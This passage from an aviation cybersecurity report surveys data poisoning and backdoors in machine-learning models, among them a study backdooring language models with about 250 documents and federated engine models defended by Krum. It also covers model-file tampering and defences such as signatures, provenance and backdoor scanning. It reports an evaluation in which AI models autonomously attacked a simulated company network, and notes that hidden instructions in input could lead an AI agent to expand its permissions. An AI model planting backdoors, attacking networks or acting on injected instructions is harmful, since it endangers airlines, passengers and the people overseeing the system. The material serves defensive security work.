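- *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) poisoned 1% of the demonstrations for robots that act on images and written commands. Its targeted attack succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method.
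- *CIS-BA* (2025) attacked an object detector, and its success rate levelled off once poisoned images exceeded about 0.9% of the training set.

For language models, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than the percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 documents could backdoor models of several sizes, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger made the models produce gibberish. This result does not establish how many records it would take to backdoor a traffic forecaster, but it is a reason to doubt that a few false records are harmless just because the archive is very large.

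### How poison could enter aviation data

Free archives of ADS-B messages are an obvious route for poisoning training data. *VizADS-B* trained its attack detector on data from OpenSky, a network of receivers run largely by volunteers, because it found no other free source with enough data for one area. Habler and Shabtai used data from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24, which collects it from thousands of ground stations. Neither study looked for or found poisoned records.

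An attacker could broadcast false messages near one of these receivers. It might be simpler to join the network as a volunteer and upload invented messages, which needs no transmitter and leaves no radio signal to trace. Where coverage overlaps, the archive's operator can check whether neighbouring receivers picked up the same message. Remote areas may have only one receiver, so false records would be hardest to catch there, and genuine records are also scarcest in those areas. An anomaly detector trained on the false records could learn to treat a particular ghost track as normal traffic.

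Spoofed positions recorded during GNSS interference are concentrated in certain regions, so even accidental contamination can make up most of the data for one route but very little of the whole archive.

Labels in shared maintenance data often come from mechanics' entries. If a repair shop records a worn pump as "no fault found", the sensor readings from before its removal are labeled as those of a healthy pump. An honest mistake and a deliberate lie look the same in the database, and a shop might lie only to hide poor work, without intending to attack a model.

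Outside labelling companies could damage a runway detector more subtly. In the earlier landing example, each camera pixel spans one metre at 3 km. If a labeller moved all four runway corners five pixels to the right in every image of one airport, the network might learn an error of about five metres at that distance on that approach. The geometric check described for camera-based landing would probably miss the error, because the corners would keep their positions relative to one another. If the airport supplied 1% of the images, a random audit of 100 labels would have a 37% chance of including none of the altered ones. Auditing some labels from every airport would be more reliable. Simulated images avoid the problem because a program can calculate the corners from known coordinates.

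Developers also save time by starting from a pre-trained model, which may already contain a backdoor. *BadNets* retrained its backdoored network for American traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones. The backdoor survived, and the trigger reduced the new network's accuracy by about 25% on average.

No published experiment appears to have poisoned an air traffic forecaster, a flight-delay model or a runway detector. The nearest comparison is *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023), which planted a backdoor in a model that predicts the paths of road vehicles.

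### A backdoor in a drone's landing system

For *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) filmed various landing pads from a small aircraft and extracted more than 5,000 images from the videos. They added a small chessboard pattern to 30% of the training images, then used the training set to retrain a network previously trained on everyday photographs. The network correctly classified 96.4% of clean test images, but only 73.3% of those with the pattern.

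This is weaker than a typical backdoor, because the network still gave the right answer on almost three quarters of the triggered images, even though the share of poisoned images was many times larger than in the robot experiment. The study does not report how often the network gave the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted. It also does not include a network trained only on clean images, so the 96.4% does not show whether poisoning reduced accuracy. Frames from one video can look nearly identical, and if such frames were in both the training and test sets, the test was easier than a flight to an unfamiliar pad.

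The researchers added the pattern to stored images and did not use the network to land an aircraft. A real system would see a pad in many frames and might combine those images with data from other sensors. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) points out that backdoors in a neural network that steers the vehicle change its commands directly, which would leave fewer opportunities for such cross-checks. Many experimental landing and taxiing systems use hand-written controllers, which have no training data to poison.

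### Federated learning between airlines

Airlines could build better maintenance models by pooling their engine records, but they regard those records as commercially sensitive. In federated learning, each operator trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the change in the parameters to a central server. The server combines the changes, usually as an average weighted by the number of records:

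*combined update = Σ (nₖ / n) · δₖ*

Here *δₖ* is operator *k*'s change, *nₖ* is its number of records and *n* is the total. The operators then train the combined model further, and the process repeats. Since the server never receives anyone's records, it cannot check them for poison.

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* gives the most detailed results on poisoning in aviation. It assigned 50 simulated C-MAPSS engines to each of four operators. The model estimated each engine's remaining life and whether it was within 30 cycles of failure. One dishonest operator added an unusually low temperature reading to 30% of its samples and labelled them healthy. Since the operators had similar amounts of data, this was roughly 7.5% of all samples.

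Trigger success in the table is the share of records from engines close to failure that the model classified as healthy after the researchers added the false reading. The figures are averages of five runs.

| How the server combines updates | Trigger success | Error on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 94.9% | 16.9 cycles |
| Median, or average without the extremes | 49.8% | 17.4 cycles |
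| Krum | 6.4% | 19.6 cycles |

With ordinary averaging and no attacker, the error was 16.6 cycles, so the poisoned model looked almost the same as a clean one. Cruder attacks were easy to notice. The error rose to 84 cycles when the dishonest operator reversed its update and multiplied it by ten.

Krum, the most effective of the defences, looks for the update that most resembles the others. It gives each update a score,

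*scoreₖ = Σ |δₖ − δⱼ|², summed over its nearest neighbours j*

and uses only the update with the lowest score. The poisoned update usually lay farther from the rest, so Krum rejected it. Krum also discarded the honest work of two or three operators in every round, which explains the larger error. Operators who trained alone, without sharing anything, had an average error of 17.9 cycles. In this experiment the defended model was therefore no more accurate than the models the airlines could have built by themselves, although their individual results varied widely.

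In one variant, each operator kept its own final layers and shared only the rest of the model. This alone did not protect reliably. Trigger success at the honest operators ranged from 14% to 100% between runs because the poison acted on the shared layers. Combining the variant with Krum reduced average success to 2.8%. The error was then 17.6 cycles, but this was measured on an easier test in which each operator's model was tested only on its own type of engine.

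The attack's success also depended on the number of operators and the engines' operating conditions. With six operators, trigger success under ordinary averaging fell to 45.8% because the honest majority diluted the poisoned updates. On engines that flew in six operating conditions, trigger success rose to 99.9%, and Krum reduced it only to 16.1%.

These results probably overstate how well Krum would do against a determined attacker. Krum's mathematical guarantee requires at least five participants when one is dishonest, so it doesn't cover the four-operator result. The trigger was also fixed in advance and not designed to get past Krum. The study cites work by Foroughi and colleagues in which an attack altered only a few layers of a network and achieved up to 97% success despite several defences of this kind. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* also warns that Krum may miss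 subtle manipulation.

The attacker would also need a way to insert the trigger, a false temperature, into the engine's readings. Someone who can alter those readings could use an evasion attack instead, without poisoning the training data. The backdoor would make the tampering easier, since it needs one false reading in one flight cycle, whereas the attack by Mode and colleagues altered three sensors for the rest of the engine's life. Nobody has tested whether the false temperature is plausible in data from a real engine.

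### Tampering with the stored model

An intruder who can write to the server that holds a finished model can add a backdoor without needing the training data. The intruder copies the model file, trains the copy a little further to add the backdoor, and replaces the original with it. If this happens after the acceptance tests, the altered model will not have gone through them.

Even very small edits to a model can matter. In the common 32-bit number format, flipping one bit turns a parameter of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably ruin the output and attract attention. Flipping another changes it by only 0.00000006, which no performance test would detect and which would almost certainly do no harm. An attacker would look for changes between these extremes.

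Optimised components have the same weakness. An intruder who altered the entries for a few kinds of encounter in the ACAS X table would leave nearly all its other advice correct. No such attack is known.

Files stored beside the model deserve the same protection. A maintenance model typically rescales each sensor reading before using it:

*z = (reading − usual value) / usual spread*

An intruder can make a worn engine look healthier without changing the model's parameters. Doubling the stored value for the usual spread of readings makes every deviation from normal appear half as large.

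Some model files can also contain program code, and malicious code in a model can run when a computer loads or executes it. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft European standard circulated for comment in May 2026, defines this as a "model deserialization attack". The attacker may then control the computer as well as the model's predictions. File formats that store only numbers and a description of the network remove most of this risk.

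### What a signature proves

Digital signatures are the standard protection against tampering with files. The developer signs a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the file. Before loading the model, the aircraft or server recalculates the hash and checks it against the signature. Either of the bit changes above would change the hash, so the computer would refuse the file.

The signature proves only that the file is the one the key holder signed, so checking it does not detect problems introduced before signing. If a developer unknowingly trains on the five false fog records, the model learns to predict a delay of 20 minutes instead of 10. It still passes the overall accuracy test, so the developer approves and signs it, and the signature is valid on every computer that installs the model.

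The signature must also cover everything that affects the output, including the scaling values and any alarm thresholds. If engineers convert the model for a different computer after approval, they create a new file that needs its own tests and signature. An attacker could also install an old version with a known weakness, since its signature is still valid. To prevent this, the receiving computer can check a signed version number and refuse older versions, with a controlled exception for engineers who need to reverse a faulty update.

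Repeating the training can reveal some changes made before the model was signed. The developer keeps the data, the code and the starting values for the random numbers, trains the model again on a separate computer, and compares the results. If a contractor secretly added a backdoor to the original model, it should show up as a difference between the two. The federated engine model has 30,018 parameters and took less than seven minutes to train, so repeating the training would take little time. For a large vision model it could be expensive, and small differences between processors may prevent an exact match. If the recorded data were already poisoned, both runs would produce the same bad model.

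### Tracing records to their source

A provenance record shows where each training example came from, when it arrived, who labelled it and which programs altered it. Ghazanfari and colleagues suggest tracking provenance for the navigation databases of air taxis, with a Merkle tree to protect the history. The tree combines the hashes of records in pairs, repeatedly, until one hash covers the whole archive. Changing any old record changes that final hash. Confirming that a particular record belongs to an archive of 10,000 takes about 14 hashes.

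This prevents someone from secretly changing the history, but it doesn't show whether a record was true when it arrived. Provenance is most useful once someone suspects a problem. If a receiver turns out to have sent false messages, the developer can find every model trained on them, remove the records and retrain.

Developers can also use provenance to limit how much any one contributor influences the model. In the fog example, if all five false records came from one source and the developer accepted only one record per source for that condition, the predicted delay would rise to about 12 minutes instead of 20. An attacker could evade this limit by registering as several volunteers, so it works only if the archive checks who its contributors are.

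Independent measurements provide better evidence that a record is true. Ying and colleagues propose building a database of authentic ADS-B messages at a ground station that also has radar, so that the operator can check each message against the radar data. Other stations could then share the database and benefit from that radar, but any mistake at the original station would spread to every model trained on its data.

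### Robust training and backdoor scanning

Robust training tries to limit the harm from false records that nobody has found. The defence by Jagielski and colleagues assumes that the developer has a rough idea of how many records could be poisoned. The algorithm looks for the model and the subset of records that fit each other best:

*minimise over θ and S: Σ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², summed over the records i in S*

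*S* must contain as many records as the developer believes are genuine. The algorithm fits a model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, refits the model and repeats until the selection stops changing. The researchers proved an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do to linear regression, and tested the method on data about health care, loans and house prices.

If the 50 fog records cluster around 10 minutes, a method that discards the worst five would remove all the false ones. But fog sometimes does delay flights by 110 minutes, and the method would then discard the records most useful for training the model. A rare event and a false record can both look like outliers, so a person has to check them against another source. An attacker could also use false values of 25 minutes instead of 110. These would be harder to tell from ordinary delays but would do less damage.

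Backdoor scanning examines the finished model. Ghazanfari and colleagues list two methods, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, as defences for aircraft cameras, but report no aviation tests of either. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give a particular answer for almost any image, and repeats this for each possible answer. If one answer needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model may have a backdoor that produces that answer. STRIP runs while the model is in use and blends each incoming image with several unrelated ones, which should change the model's answer. If the answer stays the same, a trigger in the image may be controlling it.

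Both methods suit models that choose between many categories. A landing-pad classifier with two categories gives Neural Cleanse very little to compare, and a model that outputs runway coordinates or remaining engine life has no categories. The methods also work best when the trigger is a compact pattern. The trigger in *CIS-BA* was an arrangement of ordinary objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead, which a search for a small patch could easily miss.

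*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* recommends regularly testing models on data that contain triggers, since tests on clean data did not reveal its attack. The researchers knew which false reading to add because they had planted the backdoor, but an airline would have to guess. Trying a single extreme reading in each of the model's 17 sensors would take little computing and would catch a trigger of that kind, but the number of possibilities grows quickly for combinations of sensors or sequences of readings. With ten possible values per sensor, there are 170 single readings to try, but 13,600 combinations of two sensors and 680,000 of three.

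## How a compromise spreads through connected aviation networks

An intruder who wants to swap a model file or rewrite maintenance records usually starts with an office computer or supplier account, which is easier to enter than the server that holds them, and then looks for a connection to that server. Aviation has many such connections because aircraft, airlines, airports and air traffic services exchange data all day. Harm can also spread without an intruder moving between systems. A false record may pass from one system to the next, or a failure at one supplier may halt operations at airports that nobody attacked.

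### The networks aboard an airliner

Aircraft designers group an airliner's computers into domains, according to how much damage a fault in each could do.

| Domain | What it contains | Who normally connects to it |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | Flight controls, engine control, navigation, cockpit displays | Maintenance engineers, on the ground |
| Airline information services | Maintenance reports, cabin crew tools, company messages | Airline staff and their devices |
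| Passenger information and entertainment | Seat screens, moving map, Wi-Fi | Passengers |

The passengers' moving map needs the aircraft's position, so some data has to leave the control domain. The safest barrier allows data to flow only in that direction. Many airliners use ARINC 429 wiring, in which one transmitter sends to as many as 20 receivers and no receiver can reply on the same wires. An entertainment server that only receives on such a line has no electrical means of sending a command along it.

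Newer airliners such as the Airbus A350 and Boeing 787 carry much of their control traffic on a faster network derived from office Ethernet, which works in both directions. Engineers make up for the loss of one-way wiring with a fixed plan. For each stream of data, it specifies the sender, the receivers, the longest message and the shortest gap between messages. The network's switches discard anything outside the plan, so the most a stream can carry is

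*maximum rate = longest message / shortest gap*

A stream limited to 200 bytes every 8 milliseconds can carry at most 200,000 bits per second, which is 0.2% of the capacity of a 100-megabit-per-second network. Even an intruder who controls the sending computer therefore cannot use that stream to take up the bandwidth other streams need.

Some aircraft also have software gateways that inspect traffic between domains. A gateway is more flexible than one-way wiring but gives weaker assurance, because a programming error can open an unintended path. The 787 had more connections between domains than earlier airliners, and in 2008 the FAA set special conditions requiring Boeing to show that nobody could use the passenger systems to reach or alter the systems needed for safe flight.

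### Claims that passenger systems reach the flight controls

The best-known claim dates from 2015. An FBI agent wrote in a search warrant application that security researcher Chris Roberts had told investigators he connected a laptop to entertainment equipment under his seat on several flights. According to the application, Roberts said that on one flight he had commanded an engine and moved the aircraft sideways. Roberts said the FBI had taken his words out of context, and prosecutors never charged him. Nobody has published flight data or a crew report that supports the story, so the evidence is the agent's account of what Roberts said.

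Other researchers have found weaknesses, but none has publicly demonstrated a complete path to the controls. Ruben Santamarta of the security company IOActive reported flaws in seat-screen software in 2016. Two years later, working from the ground, he reached satellite equipment on airliners in flight, though he said this posed no safety risk to the aircraft. In 2019 he analysed leaked Boeing 787 software and argued that an attacker might be able to cross from the maintenance network toward the control domain. Boeing replied that it had tried the attack in a laboratory and on an aircraft, and that other protections had blocked it. Santamarta had no 787 to test, and Boeing did not publish its tests, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

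Robert Hickey, an official at the US Department of Homeland Security, said in 2017 that his team had entered the systems of a parked Boeing 757 by radio within two days, without help from anyone on board, in a government test. The details are classified, and Boeing said the test had not broken into the flight controls. The test supports the claim that a skilled team can enter some system on an older airliner, but the public details don't show how far the team could go from there.

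GAO reported in 2020 that it knew of no successful cyberattack on an airliner's avionics, and there appears to be no public case since. An attacker who took over the seat screens could still frighten passengers with a false announcement, which the crew would have to deal with.

### Tablets, laptops and satellite links

People carry data across the barriers every day. Before departure, the crew uses a tablet, known as an electronic flight bag, to calculate takeoff speeds and engine thrust from the aircraft's weight, the weather and the runway. The crew then enters the results in the flight management system. The tablet's output therefore determines how the aircraft takes off, even if the tablet has no electronic connection to the control domain.

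A rough calculation shows how sensitive the takeoff is to weight. The speed *v* needed for takeoff rises with the square root of mass *m*, while acceleration is about thrust *T* divided by mass, so the distance along the runway is

*d = v² / 2a ∝ m² / T*

If false data makes the aircraft appear 10% lighter than it is, the tablet calculates 81% of the takeoff distance the aircraft needs. A 2,000-metre takeoff would appear to take 1,620 metres. The tablet may then recommend less thrust to reduce engine wear, which lengthens the actual takeoff further.

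Pen Test Partners, a British security company, found a weakness of this kind in Airbus's Flysmart+ software for tablets. One of its apps had a standard protection for network connections switched off, so an attacker on the same Wi-Fi network could have altered performance data while the tablet downloaded an update. Airbus corrected the app. Pen Test Partners published its findings in 2024 and did not report an attack on a crew. Pilots usually calculate the figures separately and compare them, which catches typing errors. But two tablets with the same false database would produce matching figures, so crews also need to check whether the figures are reasonable for the aircraft's size and the runway.

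Maintenance laptops have more direct access because engineers use them to read fault records and load new software, sometimes into computers in the control domain. Malware on a laptop could spread to each aircraft the engineer connects it to, if the aircraft's computers accept what it sends. These computers normally accept new software only on the ground and check each file first. A digital signature protects the files better than a checksum, but it has the limits already described for signed models.

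Satellite connections may carry passengers' internet traffic, airline messages and controllers' text messages through the same antenna. Separate encrypted channels can prevent passengers from reading or changing the other traffic, but all traffic on the link stops if the antenna or satellite service fails. An intruder at the satellite company could also delay or drop messages without being able to read them.

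### Shared data and suppliers on the ground

On the ground, air traffic services increasingly distribute data through System Wide Information Management (SWIM), a set of shared services with common formats. An organisation publishes flight, weather or airport data once, and authorised users subscribe to it. Connecting 20 publishers separately to each of 50 users would take 1,000 links, while connecting them all through one shared service takes 70. This saves money and removes many old, poorly maintained connections, but a fault in the shared service can affect all 50 users.

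An airline's operations centre uses the same kind of data to plan fuel, assign crews and choose which aircraft flies where. Much of its software runs on a cloud company's computers. Reservation companies, engine manufacturers, weather services and airport contractors have accounts on its systems or exchange files with them.

An attacker can harm an airline without entering the airline's network. In 2021 intruders stole passenger data from SITA, a technology company that serves many airlines. The theft affected about 4.5 million people at Air India alone, according to the airline. Air India could have limited how much data it gave SITA and how long SITA kept it, but improving its own passwords would not have prevented the theft.

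The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's national assessment for 2025 and 2026 ranks ransomware as the top cybercrime threat to critical infrastructure. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's files, usually by encrypting them, and demand money to restore them. Among hostile states, the assessment ranks China as the most sophisticated and active threat, and it also discusses Russia and Iran. These rankings cover the whole Canadian economy, so they don't measure how often each threat reaches an airline. They do suggest that an aviation company should prepare for criminals who want money before it prepares for someone trying to crash an aircraft.

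### How an intruder moves between systems

After entering one computer, an intruder looks for passwords, saved connections and accounts that other systems trust. Suppose a supplier's employee reveals a password. The intruder uses it to open the supplier's remote-support program, which connects to an airline's maintenance server, and finds an administrator's password there. The intruder doesn't have to break through the airline's outer defences, because the airline allows the supplier to connect.

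If an intruder has a 30% chance of getting past each of four barriers, and the barriers fail independently, the chance of getting past all four is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If one administrator password opens all four, the chance is 30%. A network diagram would show four barriers in both cases, so assessors have to check which accounts and tools the barriers share.

AI models reduce the time and skill this work requires. In a March 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, AI models attacked a simulated company network without human help. The 32-step attack would take a human expert well over ten hours. With the same computing budget, a model released in August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, while one released in February 2026 completed 9.8. A tenfold larger budget improved results by up to 59% without requiring more skill from the operator,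 so an attacker can partly replace expertise with money. In April the institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders. Against a simulated industrial control system, the models in the March evaluation completed fewer than two of seven steps on average. Neither simulation contained aviation equipment, so the results are more relevant to an airline's office networks than to its aircraft. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) said in June that such models were changing cyber threats "at a pace that demands action now", but also urged organisations to use them to find weaknesses earlier.

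### How false data gets past a barrier

Firewalls check a message's source and format, but they usually cannot detect false content. In July 2020, after a software change, a TUI check-in system assigned a child's weight to adult women with the title "Miss". UK accident investigators found that the weight on the load sheet for one flight from Birmingham was 1,244 kg too low. The crew used that figure to calculate takeoff thrust. The error was small enough for the flight to remain safe, but it shows that false data in a commercial system can affect an engine setting, and a deliberate change to passenger weights could do the same.

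The UK's flight-planning system failed on 28 August 2023 after receiving a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris across British airspace. The route contained two waypoints with the same code, DVL, one in North Dakota and the other in northern France. Software at NATS, the UK's main air traffic service provider, had to extract the British part of the route. It searched the plan for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace, found none, and moved on to the next waypoint, DVL in France. When it searched the original plan for that code, it found the American DVL first, so the exit from Britain appeared to come before the entry.

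One flight plan produced a result the programmers had not allowed for. The software shut itself down to avoid sending controllers bad data, and the backup took over, read the same plan and shut down too. Both stopped within about 20 seconds. The system had processed more than 15 million plans since it entered service, so ordinary use had given little warning that one plan could stop it.

Controllers had about four hours of flight data stored, and they could still see and direct aircraft. But staff could enter only about 60 new flight plans an hour by hand, so NATS restricted traffic. Restoring automatic processing took about six hours, partly because the engineer on call could not restart the system remotely and had to travel to the site. The failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers' journeys, according to the independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator.

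This failure was accidental, but someone who discovered a similar flaw could trigger it deliberately by filing an unusual but valid flight plan, which no test for forged messages would catch. A safer program would set aside any plan it could not process, alert a person and continue with the rest.

The backup was useless because it contained the same flaw and received the same input. Engineers sometimes describe such shared causes with a number *β*, the fraction of failures that affect both systems. If each system fails with probability *p*,

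*P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²*

If *p* is one in 1,000 and the failures have no shared causes, both systems fail together once in a million cases. If 10% of failures have a shared cause (*β* = 0.1), both fail about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often. When both systems run the same program, a flight plan it can't handle makes both fail, so *β* is effectively 1 for that kind of failure.

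A corrupted file may have caused the nationwide US ground stop of January 2023, when the system that distributes safety notices to pilots failed. NBC Philadelphia's *Flight Disruptions Ease After FAA Outage* quotes a person familiar with the matter who said that the main and backup systems had both received the file. More than 10,000 flights were late that day.

### Ransomware at Collins Aerospace

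On 19 September 2025, criminals attacked MUSE, Collins Aerospace software that lets several airlines share the same check-in desks, bag drops and gates. Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin were among the airports that lost some or all of the software's functions. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that ransomware caused the disruption.

Because the airlines all depended on MUSE, the attackers could disrupt them without entering each airline's network. Staff checked passengers in by hand, wrote out baggage labels and used laptops where they could. Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of Monday's departures because Collins could not yet supply a secure version of the software. Online check-in still worked at Brussels, so fewer passengers needed a check-in desk.

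Recovery was slow partly because removing an intruder is harder than restarting a program. An internal Heathrow memo reported by the BBC said that more than 1,000 computers might have been affected and that staff had to repair most of them in person. Collins had reportedly rebuilt its systems and put them back into use before finding that the intruders still had access.

The attack is strong evidence that criminals can disrupt airports in several countries through one supplier. It did not affect aircraft or air traffic control, and it provides no evidence that attackers could move from check-in systems to flight-deck systems.

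### The nationwide ground stop of November 2026

Official findings so far trace the FAA's ground stop of 13 November 2026 to an installation that went wrong on its telecommunications network. Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports the agency's statement that it has "no indication that this was a cyberattack or an outside nefarious actor". The FAA also said the outage was unrelated to SMART.

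FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary explanation that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave a House subcommittee on 1 December. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had tried to install a new router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and had given up. A technician returned on 13 November and again had trouble. He did not know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself correctly. He forced the installation through, which flooded a backup copper line with messages that then spread across the network.

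The flood reached about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. The network's old equipment could not handle that rate, though modern equipment easily could. Radar feeds and radio communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 air route traffic control centers. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The FAA then switched off the function that had repeated the messages, first on the routers where the trouble began and then on about 60 similar ones.

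MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the contractor, L3Harris, and said the router itself was sound. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Bedford said the event had also exposed a design flaw, and Duffy accepted that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. On 2 December Duffy asked the department's inspector general to investigate, so these explanations are preliminary and the division of blame could change. Nothing published so far supports calling the event an attack.

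The effects spread far beyond one site, which is the most worrying part for security. Only 69 of the new routers were in operation at the time, out of more than 3,600 that the FAA expects to convert. Judging from the accident, an intruder who controlled one of them might have caused a similar flood, though the FAA has since disabled the function involved. An aircraft's control network sets a fixed limit on each stream, so it would have stopped such a flood at the first switch.

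A separate outage in Dallas in September 2025 shows that a primary and a backup line may not be independent. According to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*, the FAA told American Airlines that two cut fibre-optic cables had affected both the primary and the secondary data paths. The agency said L3Harris had failed to ensure that the backups worked. The ground stop lasted about five hours, and American cancelled more than 530 flights that day.

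### What a central AI platform adds

Planning software is more useful when it can combine more data, and each extra feed is another part of the attack surface. If each of *n* feeds has an independent probability *p* of compromise in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is 1%, a program that uses one feed has a 1% chance of receiving compromised data during the year. With 200 feeds, the number the FAA gives for SMART, the chance is about 87%. The 1% is an invented figure, and the 87% assumes that the feeds are independent, which feeds that share a supplier are not. Most compromised feeds would also do little damage by themselves. Even so, the operator of such a platform should assume that one of its inputs may be wrong at any time, and design the software so that no single feed can change a recommendation by much.

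A central platform may also need access to airline schedules, staffing records and surveillance data that used to be on separate systems with separate passwords. An intruder who takes over a platform that can only read these sources could see all of them and falsify the platform's recommendations, but could not alter the original records. If developers also gave the platform write access because it was convenient for one function, the intruder could alter the records too.

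A compromise is harder to notice when everyone relies on the same source. When an airline's weather map and the FAA's disagree, people waste time, but the disagreement may also reveal that one is wrong. If everyone uses SMART's shared picture, a false storm appears on every screen and nobody has a reason to question it. Keeping a few independent sources outside the platform would preserve that check.

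SMART's advice for the whole country comes from a single office near Washington (Ortutay and Funk, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, 2026) and passes through one command center. Losing the office, the command center or the software would affect every region at once. The immediate result would be delays, since controllers can separate aircraft without SMART.

### Segmentation and least privilege

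Segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only necessary traffic between them. In a network of 40 computers that can all contact one another, there are 40 × 39, or 1,560, one-way connections to protect. Dividing them into four zones of ten leaves 360 connections inside the zones. A single controlled link in each direction between each pair of zones adds 12, for a total of 372. An intruder on one computer can directly attack nine others instead of 39.

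The controlled links need rules about content and volume as well as addresses. A link that carries weather data to a forecasting model should not carry programs or remote-control sessions. It can also reject a temperature of 90°C, or 50 updates a second from a source that normally sends one a minute. Such rules would have limited the flood of November 2026, but they would not have stopped the UK flight plan, which was valid.

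Segmentation slows emergency repairs because engineers must pass through several controlled points to reach a failed server. In the UK failure, the need for physical access prolonged the outage. Some organisations respond by leaving a remote connection permanently open, but an intruder can also use it to bypass the controls. It is better to open the connection for a named engineer for a limited time and record what that person does.

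Least privilege means that each person and program has only the permissions needed for the current task. A maintenance model needs to read engine data and write its estimate to one place, but not to alter sensor records, close a repair order or approve its own updates. An account created for a supplier should stop working when the supplier's job ends. When an AI program carries out several steps by itself, software outside the model should grant its permissions, so that an instruction hidden in the input cannot cause the model to expand them.

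Contracts matter as much as software when a supplier runs the network. After the November ground stop, Duffy said of L3Harris, "I can't get the logs because they own it" (The Straits Times, *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*). L3Harris told the Associated Press that it had given the FAA full access and officials had begun reading the logs on 14 November. Whoever is right, an operator that must negotiate for records after an outage will take longer to distinguish an accident from an intrusion. The contract should require the supplier to send the operator copies of the logs as events happen.

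### Keeping flights moving without the network

Any barrier can fail, so aviation organisations also plan to operate without the systems they may lose. During the November ground stop, some radio frequencies and radar feeds remained available. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began, and controllers and pilots landed them all safely. The FAA's halt on departures reduced the number of aircraft that controllers had to handle with unreliable equipment.

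Safe fallback operation usually has much less capacity than normal operation. Suppose an airport has 20 check-in desks that each serve 40 passengers an hour by computer but only 15 by hand. Switching to manual check-in cuts capacity from 800 passengers an hour to 300. If 600 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 300 an hour, and 900 people are waiting after three hours. Extra staff help only if the airport has desks for them and they know the manual procedure. The airport may have to cancel flights early to prevent a queue that it cannot clear by nightfall.

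The fallback also has to work for as long as the outage lasts. Paper forms may be enough for an afternoon, but a ransomware attack can disable a service for a week or more. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber Centre launches new initiative to help Canada's critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a programme that helps organisations in transport and other sectors prepare for long, widespread disruptions and practise their response. An airline could usefully practise losing its check-in system, shared data service and telephone network at the same time, because one supplier's failure might affect all three.

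A fallback for a learned forecast can be much simpler than the model. Traffic planners could use published schedules, a separate weather source and fixed limits on how many aircraft each sector accepts. This method would be less efficient, but it would not depend on the model's feeds or stored parameters. Planners would need to use it occasionally so that they don't forget how.

Recovery can reintroduce a compromise. If an intruder entered a server three weeks ago and staff restore it from last night's backup, they also restore the intruder's access. If someone altered a model before the backup, staff restore the altered version. Engineers need a clean copy from before the intrusion, so they have to know when it began.

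## How aviation organisations assess security risk

An airline or an air traffic service has far more data feeds, tablets and supplier accounts than it can protect equally well. In a security risk assessment, it identifies the threats, judges how likely they are and how they would affect safety, and decides what protection it needs. Aircraft manufacturers have established methods for this, but applying them to machine-learning components is newer, and European regulators are still writing the rules.

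### Standards for aircraft and ground systems

RTCA, a US standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE jointly publish the two main documents for aircraft, so each has two numbers. DO-326A/ED-202A sets out the process, from the plan a manufacturer agrees with the regulator to the final evidence. DO-356A/ED-203A describes methods for carrying out that process, including how to rate a threat. The two bodies revise these documents from time to time, so the manufacturer and regulator need to agree at an early stage which edition applies.

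Assessors rate the effect of an attack on the scale that engineers already use for accidental failures.

| Class | Typical effect |
|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew |
| Major | Clearly smaller margins or much more work |
| Hazardous | A large loss of margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft |

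The more severe an attack's effect, the more difficult the attack must be before the regulator accepts the remaining risk. DO-356A/ED-203A also includes "refutation", in which testers try to disprove the claim that a system is secure. Because ordinary tests confirm only that a function works as specified, these testers look for ways into the system that the specification doesn't cover.

For ground systems, EUROCAE publishes a related process standard, ED-205, and the FAA follows NIST's risk management framework. In July 2026, GAO compared NIST's guidance with the industry standards and found much the same sequence in each. The organisation defines the system, decides how much security it needs, and chooses, installs and tests security measures. Someone then decides whether to authorise the system and accept the remaining risk. After that, the organisation keeps monitoring the system and reassesses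 it after changes.

### Scope, assets and interfaces

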